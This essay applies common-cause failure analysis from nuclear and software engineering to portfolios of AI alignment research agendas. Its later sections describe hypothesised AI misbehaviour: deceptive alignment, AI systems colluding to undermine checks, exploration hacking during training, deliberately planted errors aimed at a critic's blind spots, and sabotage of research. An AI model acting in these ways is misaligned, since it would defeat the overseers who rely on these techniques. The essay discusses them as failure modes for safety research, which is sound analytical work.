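# Chance Failures and False Premises: Treating Research Agendas as Redundant Components

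## Redundant components, shared causes and research agendas

In engineering, redundancy means giving a system several components for a job that one could do, so that the system still works if one fails. Nuclear power plants, for example, have at least two emergency diesel generators. If the outside power supply fails and one generator does not start, the other can still run the reactor's cooling. Redundancy's weak point is common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause, such as a batch of bad fuel that stops both generators. Since the 1970s, engineers have developed methods for estimating how often this happens.

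Researchers now apply the same reasoning to research, above all in AI alignment, the field that develops technical means of keeping AI systems from causing harm. Alignment researchers pursue several research agendas at once in the hope that one succeeds. A research agenda is a series of projects that take the same approach to a problem. Each agenda rests on premises, claims about the world that must be true for it to succeed, and two agendas can share a premise much as two generators can share a fuel tank. But when a generator fails to start, the cause is usually chance, and engineers can count such failures over thousands of trials, whereas a premise is either true or false. It is therefore an open question how much of the engineering method still applies to research agendas.

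### Why independent failures multiply

A standby generator is idle most of the time, so engineers describe it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly selected occasion when the plant needs it. They estimate this probability from records. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture for risk analysts, lists 214 failures in 75,452 trials of emergency diesel generators across the industry, or about 0.0028 failures per demand.

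Two failures are independent if one happening does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. If two components fail independently, each with probability 0.01, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Without independence, the second factor is the probability that the second component fails *given that the first has failed*. If that is one half, both fail with probability 0.005, which is fifty times higher.

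Redundancy reduces risk greatly when components fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, the probability of harm is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

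All of this assumes that one working component is enough. Engineers call such components parallel. Components are in series when the system needs every one of them, so each added component makes failure more likely. If three components each fail independently with probability 0.2, the system fails with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, when they are in parallel, and 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488, when they are in series. Some systems fall between the two, such as one that needs any two of its three pumps. It fails when any two pumps fail, and each pair is a minimal cut set, a combination of failures just large enough to make the system fail.

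### Common causes and the beta factor

In practice, components often fail together. In *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures*, Zitrou (2006) cites an estimate that common-cause failures contribute between 20 and 80 per cent of the unavailability of reactor safety systems, and warns that an analysis that assumes independence will considerably underestimate the risk. Her examples of shared causes are miscalibrated sensors, incorrect maintenance and the surrounding environment.

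Common-cause failures must share a cause, but they need not happen at the same moment. Two idle generators can break weeks apart, and if nobody tests them in between, neither will work when the power goes out. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 guide, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, therefore distinguishes common-cause failures from cascades, in which the failure of one component causes the next to fail. Analysts can usually include a cascade directly in their model of the system. Common-cause models cover the remaining dependencies, which are too many or too obscure to include one by one.

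The simplest and most widely used of these models is the beta-factor model, which dates from 1975. It divides a component's total probability of failure, Q, into βQ, the probability of failure from causes the component shares with its duplicates, and (1 − β)Q, the probability of failure from causes of its own. The fraction β is called the beta factor.

A pair of such components can fail in two ways. A shared cause may strike, with probability βQ, and take out both. Or each may fail by itself, and because those failures are independent their probabilities multiply, to ((1 − β)Q)². The probability that the system fails is therefore approximately

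βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The sum is approximate because it double-counts the rare case in which both events occur. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. Almost all of this comes from the first term. Under full independence the total would be 0.0001, so a shared part of only one tenth makes the pair about eleven times as likely to fail.

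For more components the exponent rises and the first term stays where it is:

| Parallel components | Failure probability if independent | Failure probability with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

Course material from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, draws the real components in parallel and places one "virtual" component, representing the common cause, in series with the whole group. However many real components the engineer adds, the virtual one remains a single point of failure. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) likewise states that no amount of redundancy can bring the failure probability below that of the common cause. It adds that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, which is where a β of 0.1 comes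 from. Where common causes are significant, it says, a designer usually gains little from more than two or three identical units.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always destroys every component in the group. It therefore cannot represent an event that fails two pumps out of three, and Zitrou calls it pessimistic for that reason. Another weakness matters more for research agendas. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, point out that analysts using models of this family cannot use information about why one component failed. The fraction β is an average over all causes. If a generator has just stopped because of contaminated fuel, its neighbour on the same tank is much more likely to fail than β suggests, but if the cause was a cracked bolt, the neighbour may be less likely to fail.

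### The four stages of a common-cause analysis

The beta factor is one tool in a longer procedure, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide divides into four stages. O'Connor and Mosleh show what each stage adds using an invented cooling system with three pumps and two generators, which needs only one pump running.

1. System logic. The analyst learns how the system works, decides where its boundaries lie, and sets out which combinations of failures bring it down. In the cooling system there are four minimal cut sets. The loss of both generators is one, and the loss of all three pumps is another. The other two are mixtures, such as the second generator together with the one pump that does not depend on it.

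2. Identification of component groups. The analyst looks for components that one cause could plausibly strike together, and drops the groups that could make no real difference to the result. Pumps 1 and 2 share a room and a maintenance team. Pumps 1 and 3 stand in different rooms but share an installation procedure, so pump 1 belongs to two groups. The generators share all of these things with each other.

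3. Modelling and data. For each group the analyst adds a new event to the logic, "these components fail through a shared cause", chooses a model such as the beta factor to give it a probability, and estimates the parameters from records of past multiple failures. Such failures are rare, and a single plant seldom has enough of them, which is why operators in many countries pool their records. In the example each generator fails with probability 0.006, and 2 per cent of that is shared.

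4. Quantification. The analyst puts the numbers into the logic, calculates the probability that the system fails, and varies the inputs to see which of them matter. The cooling system fails with probability 0.000167. Had every failure been independent, it would have been about 0.000048. Nearly three quarters of the larger figure comes from a single event, the failure of both generators through a shared cause, although only one generator failure in fifty is of that kind.

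The first two stages depend mainly on someone who knows the system and asks what its parts have in common. The only numbers in the second stage are rough, deliberately cautious estimates, which the analyst uses to drop unimportant groups. The third stage depends on a record of many failures among many similar components.

### Chance, ignorance and conditional independence

The probabilities in such an analysis can express two different things. Stochastic uncertainty, which engineers also call aleatory, is uncertainty about the outcome of a chance process, and it remains even when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about a fixed fact, which evidence can reduce. The lecture on uncertainty illustrates both with a safety relief valve. How many times a given valve will operate before it fails is a stochastic matter: knowledge of the valve's failure rate will not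 tell an engineer which operation will be the last. The true value of the failure rate is an epistemic matter, and more tests will narrow it down. (Whether the two kinds differ in the world, or only in how an analyst chooses to describe it, is a matter of dispute.)

Probability can also measure epistemic uncertainty if we interpret it as a degree of belief, or credence. An engineer who thinks 19 to 1 are fair odds that the valve's failure rate lies below some figure has a credence of 0.95 that it does. The rate is a fixed number, and the 0.95 describes the engineer's information about it.

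When several outcomes depend on the same unknown fact, they are correlated for anyone who doesn't know it. Suppose someone holds a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides, and an onlooker has a credence of 0.5 in each. The onlooker's probability of heads on the first toss is 0.75. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.625, the average of 0.25 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one. If the tosses were independent, it would be 0.75², or about 0.56. The first toss is evidence about the coin, though it has no physical effect on the second, so after one head the onlooker should raise the probability of another from 0.75 to about 0.83.

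Once the onlooker knows which coin it is, each toss of a fair coin comes up heads with probability one half, whatever the last one did. The tosses are then conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent given some third fact, in this case which coin it is. Someone who doesn't know which coin it is, but multiplies the probabilities as though the tosses were independent, will get the wrong answer.

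### Research agendas as parallel components

Alignment researchers once tended to speak of finding "the" solution to the alignment problem. Dung and Mai call this the unitary model and see the field moving away from it towards what safety engineers call defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety survives if some fail. They note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, that Google DeepMind appeals to it for the risk of misuse, and that the researcher Neel Nanda has argued for treating interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as one layer among several. They favour defence in depth themselves because they think no single technique can be made reliable enough when the possible harm is catastrophic.

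They call alignment techniques redundant in the exact sense that each one is *meant* to be sufficient to ensure safety. The research is supposed to find out whether a technique would in fact be sufficient.

An agenda, though, is research that may or may not produce a usable technique, whereas a technique is something developers apply to an AI system, together with others if they are compatible. Two agendas can therefore back each other up even if no one could build both results into the same system, since developers could use whichever technique became available. Dung and Mai make a similar point about keeping methods in reserve for changed conditions, and they themselves move from techniques to agendas when they draw conclusions about which research to prioritise.

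Treating research agendas as redundant components assumes that they work in parallel, so that the success of any one is enough. This assumption can be false. Suppose that one agenda aims to train AI systems to be honest and another aims to develop a test that distinguishes honest systems from those that only appear honest. If developers need both before they can safely deploy anything, the agendas are in series. The failure of either one prevents safe deployment, and funding the second does not protect against the failure of the first. The premises of a single agenda can also be in series. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, works only if the raters recognise good performance and the reward model, which learns to imitate the raters, represents their preferences faithfully.

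### A running example

We can test the engineering method on a small portfolio with fictitious numbers. It contains three alignment agendas, which are in parallel because the success of any one would be enough. Their methods differ, but all three depend on people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, so they share the premise that judging an AI's work is easier than doing it. This is plainly true for some work, such as a sudoku, which anyone can check in a minute or two however long it took to solve. It is much less obvious for a long scientific argument or a very large computer program.

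The person assessing the portfolio has a credence of 0.3 that the premise is false. If it is false, all three agendas fail. If it is true, each agenda still fails with probability 0.4 for reasons of its own, such as the method proving too expensive or the team never getting it to work outside the laboratory. These failures are independent of one another, so the three agendas are conditionally independent given that the premise is true, but they are not independent for an assessor who does not know whether it is true.

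## Telling a chance failure from a false premise

Research can fail at three levels. A project fails when its staff leave, its money runs out or someone botches the main experiment. An agenda, which spans many projects, fails when one of its premises is false, because no project can then deliver what the agenda needs. After an agenda succeeds, the technique it produced can still fail in use on some inputs.

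Projects and finished techniques can fail in ways that can be counted, as generators do. A funder with hundreds of projects could count how many lose their staff, and developers who use a technique on thousands of inputs could count how many it gets wrong. A false premise can't be counted this way because it doesn't vary from one project to the next. If judging an AI's work is no easier than doing it, that is true throughout every project.

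Whether a cause of failure is fixed is a separate matter from whether several agendas share it. A false premise that only one agenda relies on makes only that agenda fail, while a chance event can make several fail together, as when their only funder goes bankrupt. In the running example, each agenda has a 0.4 probability of failing for reasons of its own, which include both chance events and fixed causes. A team that falls apart is bad luck, but a method that is too expensive may be so for anyone who tries it. This mixture doesn't affect the calculated probability that all three agendas fail, as long as the reasons are independent, but it matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for a second attempt.

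### Four questions to ask about a failure

The simplest test is to ask whether another competent team would fail if it repeated the work. A useful repetition keeps the method and premises but changes the staff, equipment and luck. If everything stayed the same, down to the hairline crack in a bolt, a generator that failed once would fail again, and no failure would look like chance. If the second team succeeds, the fault lay with the first project. If it fails too, that is evidence of a false premise, though not proof, because both teams may have lacked the same thing, such as enough computing power, or made the same mistake, as separate teams of programmers sometimes do.

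It also helps to ask whether the cause changes from one trial to the next. Even the common causes that engineers study do. Contaminated fuel can stop both generators at a plant, but the tank gets new fuel at the next delivery, and other plants have their own tanks. Engineers can therefore count how often such causes occur across many plants and years, and estimate a beta factor. A shared premise is either true for every agenda that relies on it or false for all of them, in every laboratory and every year, so no record of past cases shows how often it is false.

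Working out a failure rate also requires a population of similar cases, which may have to be large. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. To qualify for the second-highest safety level with 99 per cent confidence, a system needs a history of 46,000 demands without a failure, which is more times than anyone will try an alignment agenda. A system that failed on average once in 10,000 demands would have a probability of 0.9999^46,000, or about 1 per cent, of getting through all 46,000.

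The last question is whether someone could get evidence that settles the matter before anyone has to bet on it. The test is what evidence they could get in practice, because in principle a thorough enough inspection would find the crack even in a generator. A premise about AI systems that don't exist yet may be impossible to test for years, which would make it look like chance, but it would still be one fact that several agendas share. Where the four answers conflict, the one about whether the cause changes between trials should count most, because it determines whether a second attempt or a second agenda gives any protection.

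Suppose one of the three agendas in the running example aims to train a "critic", an AI system that points out errors in another system's programs so that a person can judge them. The table applies the four questions to one failure at each level.

| Question | The lead engineer leaves | Judging turns out to be no easier than doing | The finished critic misses an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would another team fail too? | Probably not | Yes | On the same program, yes; on most others, no |
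| Does the cause change between trials? | Yes, with each project | No | The critic's weakness stays; the programs change |
| Do similar cases yield a rate? | Yes, other projects of that size | No | Yes, the other programs it checks |
| Could evidence settle it in advance? | Hardly | In part | The rate, yes; the next program, no |

A funder can do the most when the answer is "in part". Researchers could plant errors in programs and see whether people judge the programs better with the critic's help than without it. That would test the premise on programs with known errors, but the agenda depends on the premise also holding for work that no person could have done, which is harder to test.

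### Random and systematic failures in software

Software engineers have argued for decades over whether a flaw that is always present can have a failure rate. Safety standards such as IEC 61508 distinguish two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear and happens at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or manufacture, and recurs in the same circumstances until someone corrects the mistake. Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures are systematic. *RIL-1101* (2014), a draft U.S. document on hazards in digital safety systems, contrasts hardware failures, which typically occur in one component, with engineering deficiencies in complex digital systems, which tend to be pervasive.

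Daniels and Tudor argue that a failure rate for software is usually meaningless. Engineers calculating the reliability of a whole system want a number for its software too, but they think that number should be either 1 or 0. They dispute the common assumption that running a program is a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each end in success or failure, with the same probability of success every time.

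One of their counterexamples is a program whose counter can go no higher than 65,535. The program works until the counter is full, but on the next run the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer, so the probability of success is 1 for all the early runs and then 0. Another is a program that cannot handle 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours of faultless operation by 28 February 2020, one day before it failed. They also cite the real case of the Ariane 5 rocket, where the change from Ariane 4's conditions had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

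Safety standards differ on whether software failure can be treated statistically. IEC 61508 accepts statistical methods for software, but RTCA, which publishes the aviation standard DO-178C, does not let engineers use software failure rates in a safety assessment the way they use hardware failure rates.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. His example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A trial begins with all the device's memory set to zero. A warning signal then stays on for a specified time, and the device either issues the shutdown command or fails to. If the operators reset the memory before every trial, no counter can fill up, and each trial is independent of those before it. The flaw is the same in every trial, but the signals vary with the operating conditions.

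The probability of failure on demand is then a sum over all possible inputs:

P(failure) = Σ P(input) × F(input)

where F(input) is 1 if the program fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. The program determines every F and contains no chance at all. All the chance is in P(input), the probability that a given input turns up. Suppose a program mishandles certain patterns of sensor readings, and these make up 3 in every 10,000 demands. Its failure probability is 0.0003. If the plant starts to run hotter and the same patterns become ten times as common, the probability rises to 0.003, although nobody has touched the program.

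This explains why the leap-year example doesn't persuade Ladkin. The date is one of the program's inputs, and all future dates lie outside the tested range, so a careful statistician would never have had the high confidence that Daniels and Tudor describe. Ladkin does agree with them that engineers can't simply apply a number from the standard's table to their own program.

A deterministic program can also be unpredictable in practice. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, give the example of a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same output for the same prompt. Someone could in principle calculate the output by hand, but for a good generator this would take more computing resources than anyone has. They conclude that statistics applies wherever a program's path is uncertain, whatever the reason.

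For a device like the reactor shutdown system, Ladkin has the stronger argument, and *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that such statistical methods have successfully assessed the protection systems of British nuclear plants. Rejecting all failure rates also has a drawback. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors have run for decades without a software failure. Because their software predates IEC 61508, the standard nominally requires the company to rewrite it for any new safety-critical use, which would replace a program that has a long record with one that has none.

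But the reply works only if something varies from trial to trial, and does so in the same way in the future as it did in the tests. Engineers sometimes have to construct that variation. According to a 2015 summary from an advisory subcommittee of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one team set out to estimate the failure probability of a test reactor's control system by taking its inputs from the accident scenarios in a risk assessment. The same subcommittee doubted another proposal, in which experts would convert the density of faults in a program into a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor would share that doubt, since they point out that a fault does nothing until the conditions that trigger it occur.

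### What could play the part of demands in research

For a finished technique, the demands are the tasks it meets, so even a false assumption can produce a failure rate. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software held back the ground spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing-gear struts registered weight. Daniels and Tudor stress that the software did exactly what its requirements specified, and that the requirements were at fault. Whoever wrote them assumed that an aircraft on the ground would promptly have weight on both struts. Because that is true of most landings but was not true of this one, the software had a certain probability of failure per landing.

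The premise of the running example, that judging is easier than doing, may hold for only 95 tasks in 100, and a technique built on it would go wrong on some of the other five. The assessor should therefore say for what share of tasks the premise has to hold. The claim "Judging is easier than doing for at least 99 per cent of the tasks that matter" includes a frequency, but it is still either true or false, and the tasks that happen to come up later will not change which. If the real figure is 95 per cent, every agenda that requires 99 has failed.

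The rate also depends on where the tasks come from. Daniels and Tudor mention malicious code hidden in a program to wait for a chosen trigger. Testing on ordinary inputs will miss it, and Ladkin grants that modelling becomes difficult when triggers don't turn up at random. An AI system that deliberately placed its errors where the critic was weakest would create the same difficulty. The critic's error rate on ordinary programs would then be a poor guide to how often it misses such errors. So even a technique in use resembles a component only as long as nothing selects its inputs to exploit its weaknesses.

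Projects work less well as demands. If the premise is true, different projects will succeed or fail for different reasons, and a funder with enough of them could estimate their success rate. If it is false, they all fall short of the agenda's goal. Results therefore vary between projects only if the premise is true, and the assessor doesn't know whether it is.

That leaves whole agendas as the trials, each drawn from a population of similar agendas. Software engineering has a precedent for this as well. Littlewood and Rushby studied protection systems with two channels, one complex and the other so simple that it might contain no faults. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact, much like the truth of a premise, but they still give imperfection a probability and use it to calculate the probability that the pair fails. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*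 explains how to read the probability of imperfection as a frequency, namely the fraction of programs that are imperfect among those of the same size and function developed by the same methods. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, likewise uses confidence that a program has no faults to predict that it will run without failure.

### Choosing a reference class

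A frequency of this kind depends on which cases the assessor counts as similar. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Ladkin illustrates it with a healthy man of sixty about to take two strides forward. If he is standing on the parapet of a fifty-storey building, he will almost certainly die. At a tram stop his chances depend on the trams, and on his own lawn he runs only the small risk of a sudden medical emergency. All three situations involve a healthy man of sixty taking two strides, but his probability of dying is different in each.

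Ladkin's remedy is to specify the circumstances until a regularity appears. Engineers can often do that and still have enough data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lecture on uncertainty lists 214 failures in 75,452 trials of emergency diesel generators and, separately, 12 failures in 419 trials of generators kept for station blackouts, in which a plant loses both its normal and its emergency power. The second group's failure rate is about 0.029 per demand, ten times that of the first. An engineer who merged the two groups would get a rate of 0.003, which is nearly right for most of the generators but far too low for those kept for blackouts. As the Commission notes, pooling data increases confidence in the estimate for the population but not necessarily in the estimate for the plant in question.

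The remedy soon runs out of cases when applied to research agendas. The critic agenda belongs to the class of all machine-learning research programmes, to the smaller class of attempts to check one machine with another, and to the class of agendas that depend on people judging work they could not do themselves. Even if someone counted the successes in each class, the success rates could differ as much as those of the two groups of generators. The broad class has many members that provide little evidence about this premise. Members of the narrow class share the premise, so they succeed or fail on it together and count as a single case.

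More data alone would not resolve this last difficulty. A funder might learn something about how often researchers' premises turn out false from a hundred failed agendas if each had a different premise, but if they all shared one, they would be closer to a single trial than to a hundred.

### What the probabilities mean

Whether the assessor may assign a probability such as 0.3 to a premise depends on what probability is. If probabilities are frequencies, a component's failure probability refers to a population. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) describes this probability as the fraction of a large number of equivalent components that would fail if each faced the same range of demands. Nobody needs to run this test, but it must be possible in principle.

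The philosopher Karl Popper defended a related view, that probability is a property of the physical set-up. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (Singpurwalla, Arnold and colleagues, 2017) describes this property, called a propensity, as a tendency in the physical world that appears as a relative frequency. Unlike a generator, which can have a tendency to fail, the claim that judging is easier than doing has no tendency to be false, and there is no population of worlds in which to count how often it is false.

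On either view, the 0.3 calls for more caution than the generator's 0.0028. Anyone can check the generator's figure against the records, while two careful assessors could look at the same evidence about the premise and say 0.1 and 0.6. But a strict frequentist who therefore refuses to assign the premise a probability still has to decide whether to fund a fourth agenda that rests on it, and that decision will depend on how likely the premise seems.

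Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, held that all probabilities are credences, including those of coins and generators. He defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would take either side of a bet on it. This view seems to leave no room for an unknown failure rate that engineers discover, and de Finetti addressed this problem with the concept of exchangeability. A series of trials is exchangeable for a person if reordering the results doesn't change the probability they assign to the series. For example, an engineer treats three trials as exchangeable if they consider "failure, success, success" exactly as probable as "success, success, failure", and likewise for every other rearrangement.

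De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series in this way must have the same credences as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown rate θ. For a particular sequence with k failures in n trials, the probability is

P = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ)

where F describes the person's credences about θ. Given θ the trials are independent, and without it they are correlated. The coin that is either fair or two-headed is a simple case. If θ stands for the chance of heads, F puts half its weight on 0.5 and half on 1. Singpurwalla and colleagues build on this theorem when they separate an item's reliability, which they treat as a propensity, from its "survivability", a personal probability that averages over what the person believes about the propensity.

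The theorem also shows why a long record brings people's probabilities closer together. Suppose one engineer begins as though she had already seen one failure in two trials, and another as though he had seen ten in a hundred. Their probabilities that the next generator fails are 0.5 and 0.1. After they see 214 failures in 75,452 trials, their probabilities are 215/75,454 and 224/75,552, or about 0.0028 and 0.0030. If they had instead seen only one trial, a failure, their probabilities would be 0.67 and 0.11, further apart than when they started. Credences about research agendas usually rest on a short record like this one.

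So on de Finetti's view, we can still distinguish a generator from a premise without using two kinds of probability. As evidence about generators accumulates, the credence that the next one fails settles near 0.0028 and the next start remains uncertain, whereas accumulating evidence about a premise moves the credence that it is true towards 0 or 1.

Exchangeability is itself a judgement, however, and often the wrong one for a mixed portfolio. The three agendas of the running example are exchangeable because the assessor knows nothing that distinguishes them. If a fourth is added that does not depend on human supervision, the agendas are no longer exchangeable. Two failures among the original three would cast doubt on the shared premise, and so on the third agenda, but the failure of one of the three and the fourth would cast less. The assessor therefore needs to know which agendas failed,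 not just how many. The exact theorem also requires a series that could go on indefinitely, which is close to true of generator starts but not of a list of three agendas.

The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen took a more practical view in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009). As Chabridon (2020) summarizes it in a lecture on reliability, the classification is more a choice the analyst makes in building a model than a matter of nature. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lecture has an example from welding. How fast a crack grows depends partly on how much copper the surrounding metal contains. The copper content is a matter of chance for a weld that an inspector picks at random, but for one particular weld it is a fact that a laboratory could measure, so the right model depends on which weld the question is about.

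Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still think the distinction is worth drawing because it shows which uncertainties an analyst could reduce. More importantly, they note that ignorance of a fact that affects several events can make those events dependent when they would otherwise be independent. An analyst who misses this will misjudge a system with several parts. A National Academies panel that reviewed methods for estimating earthquake risk was less comfortable with leaving the classification to the analyst. It concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. It also asked analysts to explain the basis for their choice of model, because other equally valid choices would lead to different decisions.

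### Does reclassifying an uncertainty change the answer?

Unwin and colleagues tested this at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a U.S. government laboratory. They modelled a weld on a pipe in a nuclear plant. A crack may start in the weld and grow through the pipe wall, and the model calculates the pressure at which the pipe would burst after 60 years. Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, including the stress that welding leaves in the metal and the strength of the material.

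They ran the model under eight classifications. One treated every main input as a matter of chance, another treated every main input as a fixed but unknown quantity, and five were mixtures, such as one with only the welding stress as a fixed unknown. Across these seven, each input kept the same probability distribution and only its label changed. In the eighth, two inputs varied by chance over ranges that were themselves uncertain.

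The labels mattered because they determined which of two nested loops drew each input. The outer loop drew one set of values for the fixed unknowns. The inner loop held those values and drew 3,000 sets for the inputs that varied by chance. Repeating this for 3,000 outer draws gave nine million burst pressures for each classification.

When the team pooled all nine million results, the eight classifications gave virtually the same distribution, but the results diverged when they kept the two loops apart. For each outer draw, they averaged the burst pressures from the inner loop. They then calculated the average pressure that the weld would exceed with 95 per cent probability, a figure that a cautious operator might use. It differed between classifications by more than 30 megapascals, about twice the pipe's operating pressure. Other cautious measures also shifted, though the lowest values were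 hard to compare because about 17 per cent of the simulated welds had cracked right through and had a burst pressure of zero. Unwin and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants to keep the distinction needs a more consistent and defensible basis for drawing it. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) similarly warns that labelling uncertainties and separating them into two loops can lead analysts to misread their results.

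Because the pooled results agree, a decision-maker who cares only about the overall probability can ignore the labels for a single weld, but not once there are two components. The coin that is either fair or two-headed shows why. Two heads in a row are more likely if the holder keeps one coin than if he picks a new one, with the same even odds, for every toss, even though the chance of heads on any single toss is the same either way.

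An assessor would make the same mistake by treating the 0.3 in the running example as bad luck that affects each agenda independently. The estimated risk for each agenda would stay the same, but the estimated risk of all three failing together would be too low.

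## Mapping agendas to the premises they share

To avoid that mistake, the assessor needs to identify the premises the agendas share before calculating anything. Engineers do the equivalent in the second stage of a common-cause analysis, when they look for components that share a location, a design or a maintenance team.

This kind of search can miss a shared premise. Two agendas may have different staff, methods and laboratories but both depend on the premise that judging work is easier than doing it. To find such a premise, the assessor has to work out what each agenda takes for granted.

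### Writing an agenda as an argument

The first step is to write each agenda as an argument for the conclusion that it will succeed. For the critic agenda in the running example, the argument might be:

1. With the critic's comments, people can tell good programs from bad ones, including programs they could not have written.
2. The critic reports the serious errors it finds.
3. If developers reward a system for programs that people judge to be good, it learns to write good programs.
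4. It continues to do so when nobody is checking.
5. Developers can afford to train systems this way.

For each claim, the assessor then asks whether the agenda could still succeed if the claim were false. If it could, the claim is not a premise. For example, the team may plan to build the critic from the same model as the system it checks, but if that works badly, they can use another model. Claim 4 is less clear-cut, because developers could have people check every program forever. The assessor should therefore record the premise as "either claim 4 is true or permanent human checking is used".

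Safety engineers already write arguments like this, called safety cases, in which they set out their evidence that people can safely use a system for some specific purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for a technique in which two AI systems debate a question, a person judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. Their imagined system does AI research inside an AI company, where it might sabotage the work by producing false results. They make four main claims:

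1. Training has made the system good at debating.
2. A system that is good at debating is mostly honest.
3. It does not become much less honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the few errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues also list the assumptions behind these claims. People must reward correct answers reliably enough. A dishonest debater must not be able to win with an "obfuscated argument", a false argument whose flaw neither debater has the computing power to find. There must be no "exploration hacking", in which a system avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that would reveal something it is concealing. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to rule this out, and that nobody can currently make a strong safety case of this kind.

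This version of debate works only on questions where small changes in the probabilities used in the argument do not change the answer much. The assumption that questions meet this condition is not needed for safety, because on other questions debate gives no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. An assessor of research agendas should still list the assumption, because an agenda also fails if it produces a safe technique that nobody can use.

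Finally, the assessor draws up a table with a row for each agenda and a column for each premise, and marks the premises each agenda needs. A column with several marks shows a shared premise, like a room that houses several pumps. The assessor has to be careful with wording, because two research teams may describe the same premise differently or use the same phrase for different premises.

### Dung and Mai's techniques and failure modes

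Dung and Mai published a table of this kind in a preprint in October 2025, and their paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference in July 2026. They knew of no earlier work devoted to which alignment techniques fail together, though others had noticed the problem. The essay *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) recommended combining many techniques and called independence perhaps the weakest assumption in its own calculation.

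In Dung and Mai's example of ten techniques, the probability that all of them fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently and one in ten if they always fail together.

They consider seven techniques that aim to make a system safe through its training or design, and leave out others such as monitoring:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
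- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those ratings with ratings by an AI system that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- AI debate has two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.
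- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

For Dung and Mai, a failure mode is any condition that gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing to keep a system safe. In the terms used here, it is the opposite of a premise. They look for general failure modes, which could affect very different techniques, and leave out those specific to one family. Debate, for example, fails if people are as easily persuaded of falsehoods as of truths, but that would not matter much to the other techniques. Their seven general failure modes are:

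- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of a safe system, which includes any loss of performance.
- Extreme capabilities: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deceptive alignment: from early in training, AI systems have a strong tendency to pretend that they share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine techniques in which one system checks another.
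- Emergent misalignment: narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, as when researchers trained language models to write insecure code and the models began to behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging no easier: judging a task is not substantially easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalization: systems learn to behave well in alignment training but behave dangerously in other situations.

Dung and Mai assess each technique against the seven conditions and give a brief reason for each mark, based on how the technique works and on published research. They judge RLHF safe from collusion because the feedback comes directly from people and no small group has much influence over it. They judge debate vulnerable to extreme capabilities because a person has to follow the arguments, and they point out that gorillas could not judge a debate between humans. They argue that Scientist AI escapes deceptive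 alignment because a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone.

Dung and Mai justify some of their judgments by analogy. The main experiment on emergent misalignment used OpenAI models, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI trained them with AI feedback. But Dung and Mai mark RLAIF as vulnerable because it changes a model in much the same way as RLHF does.

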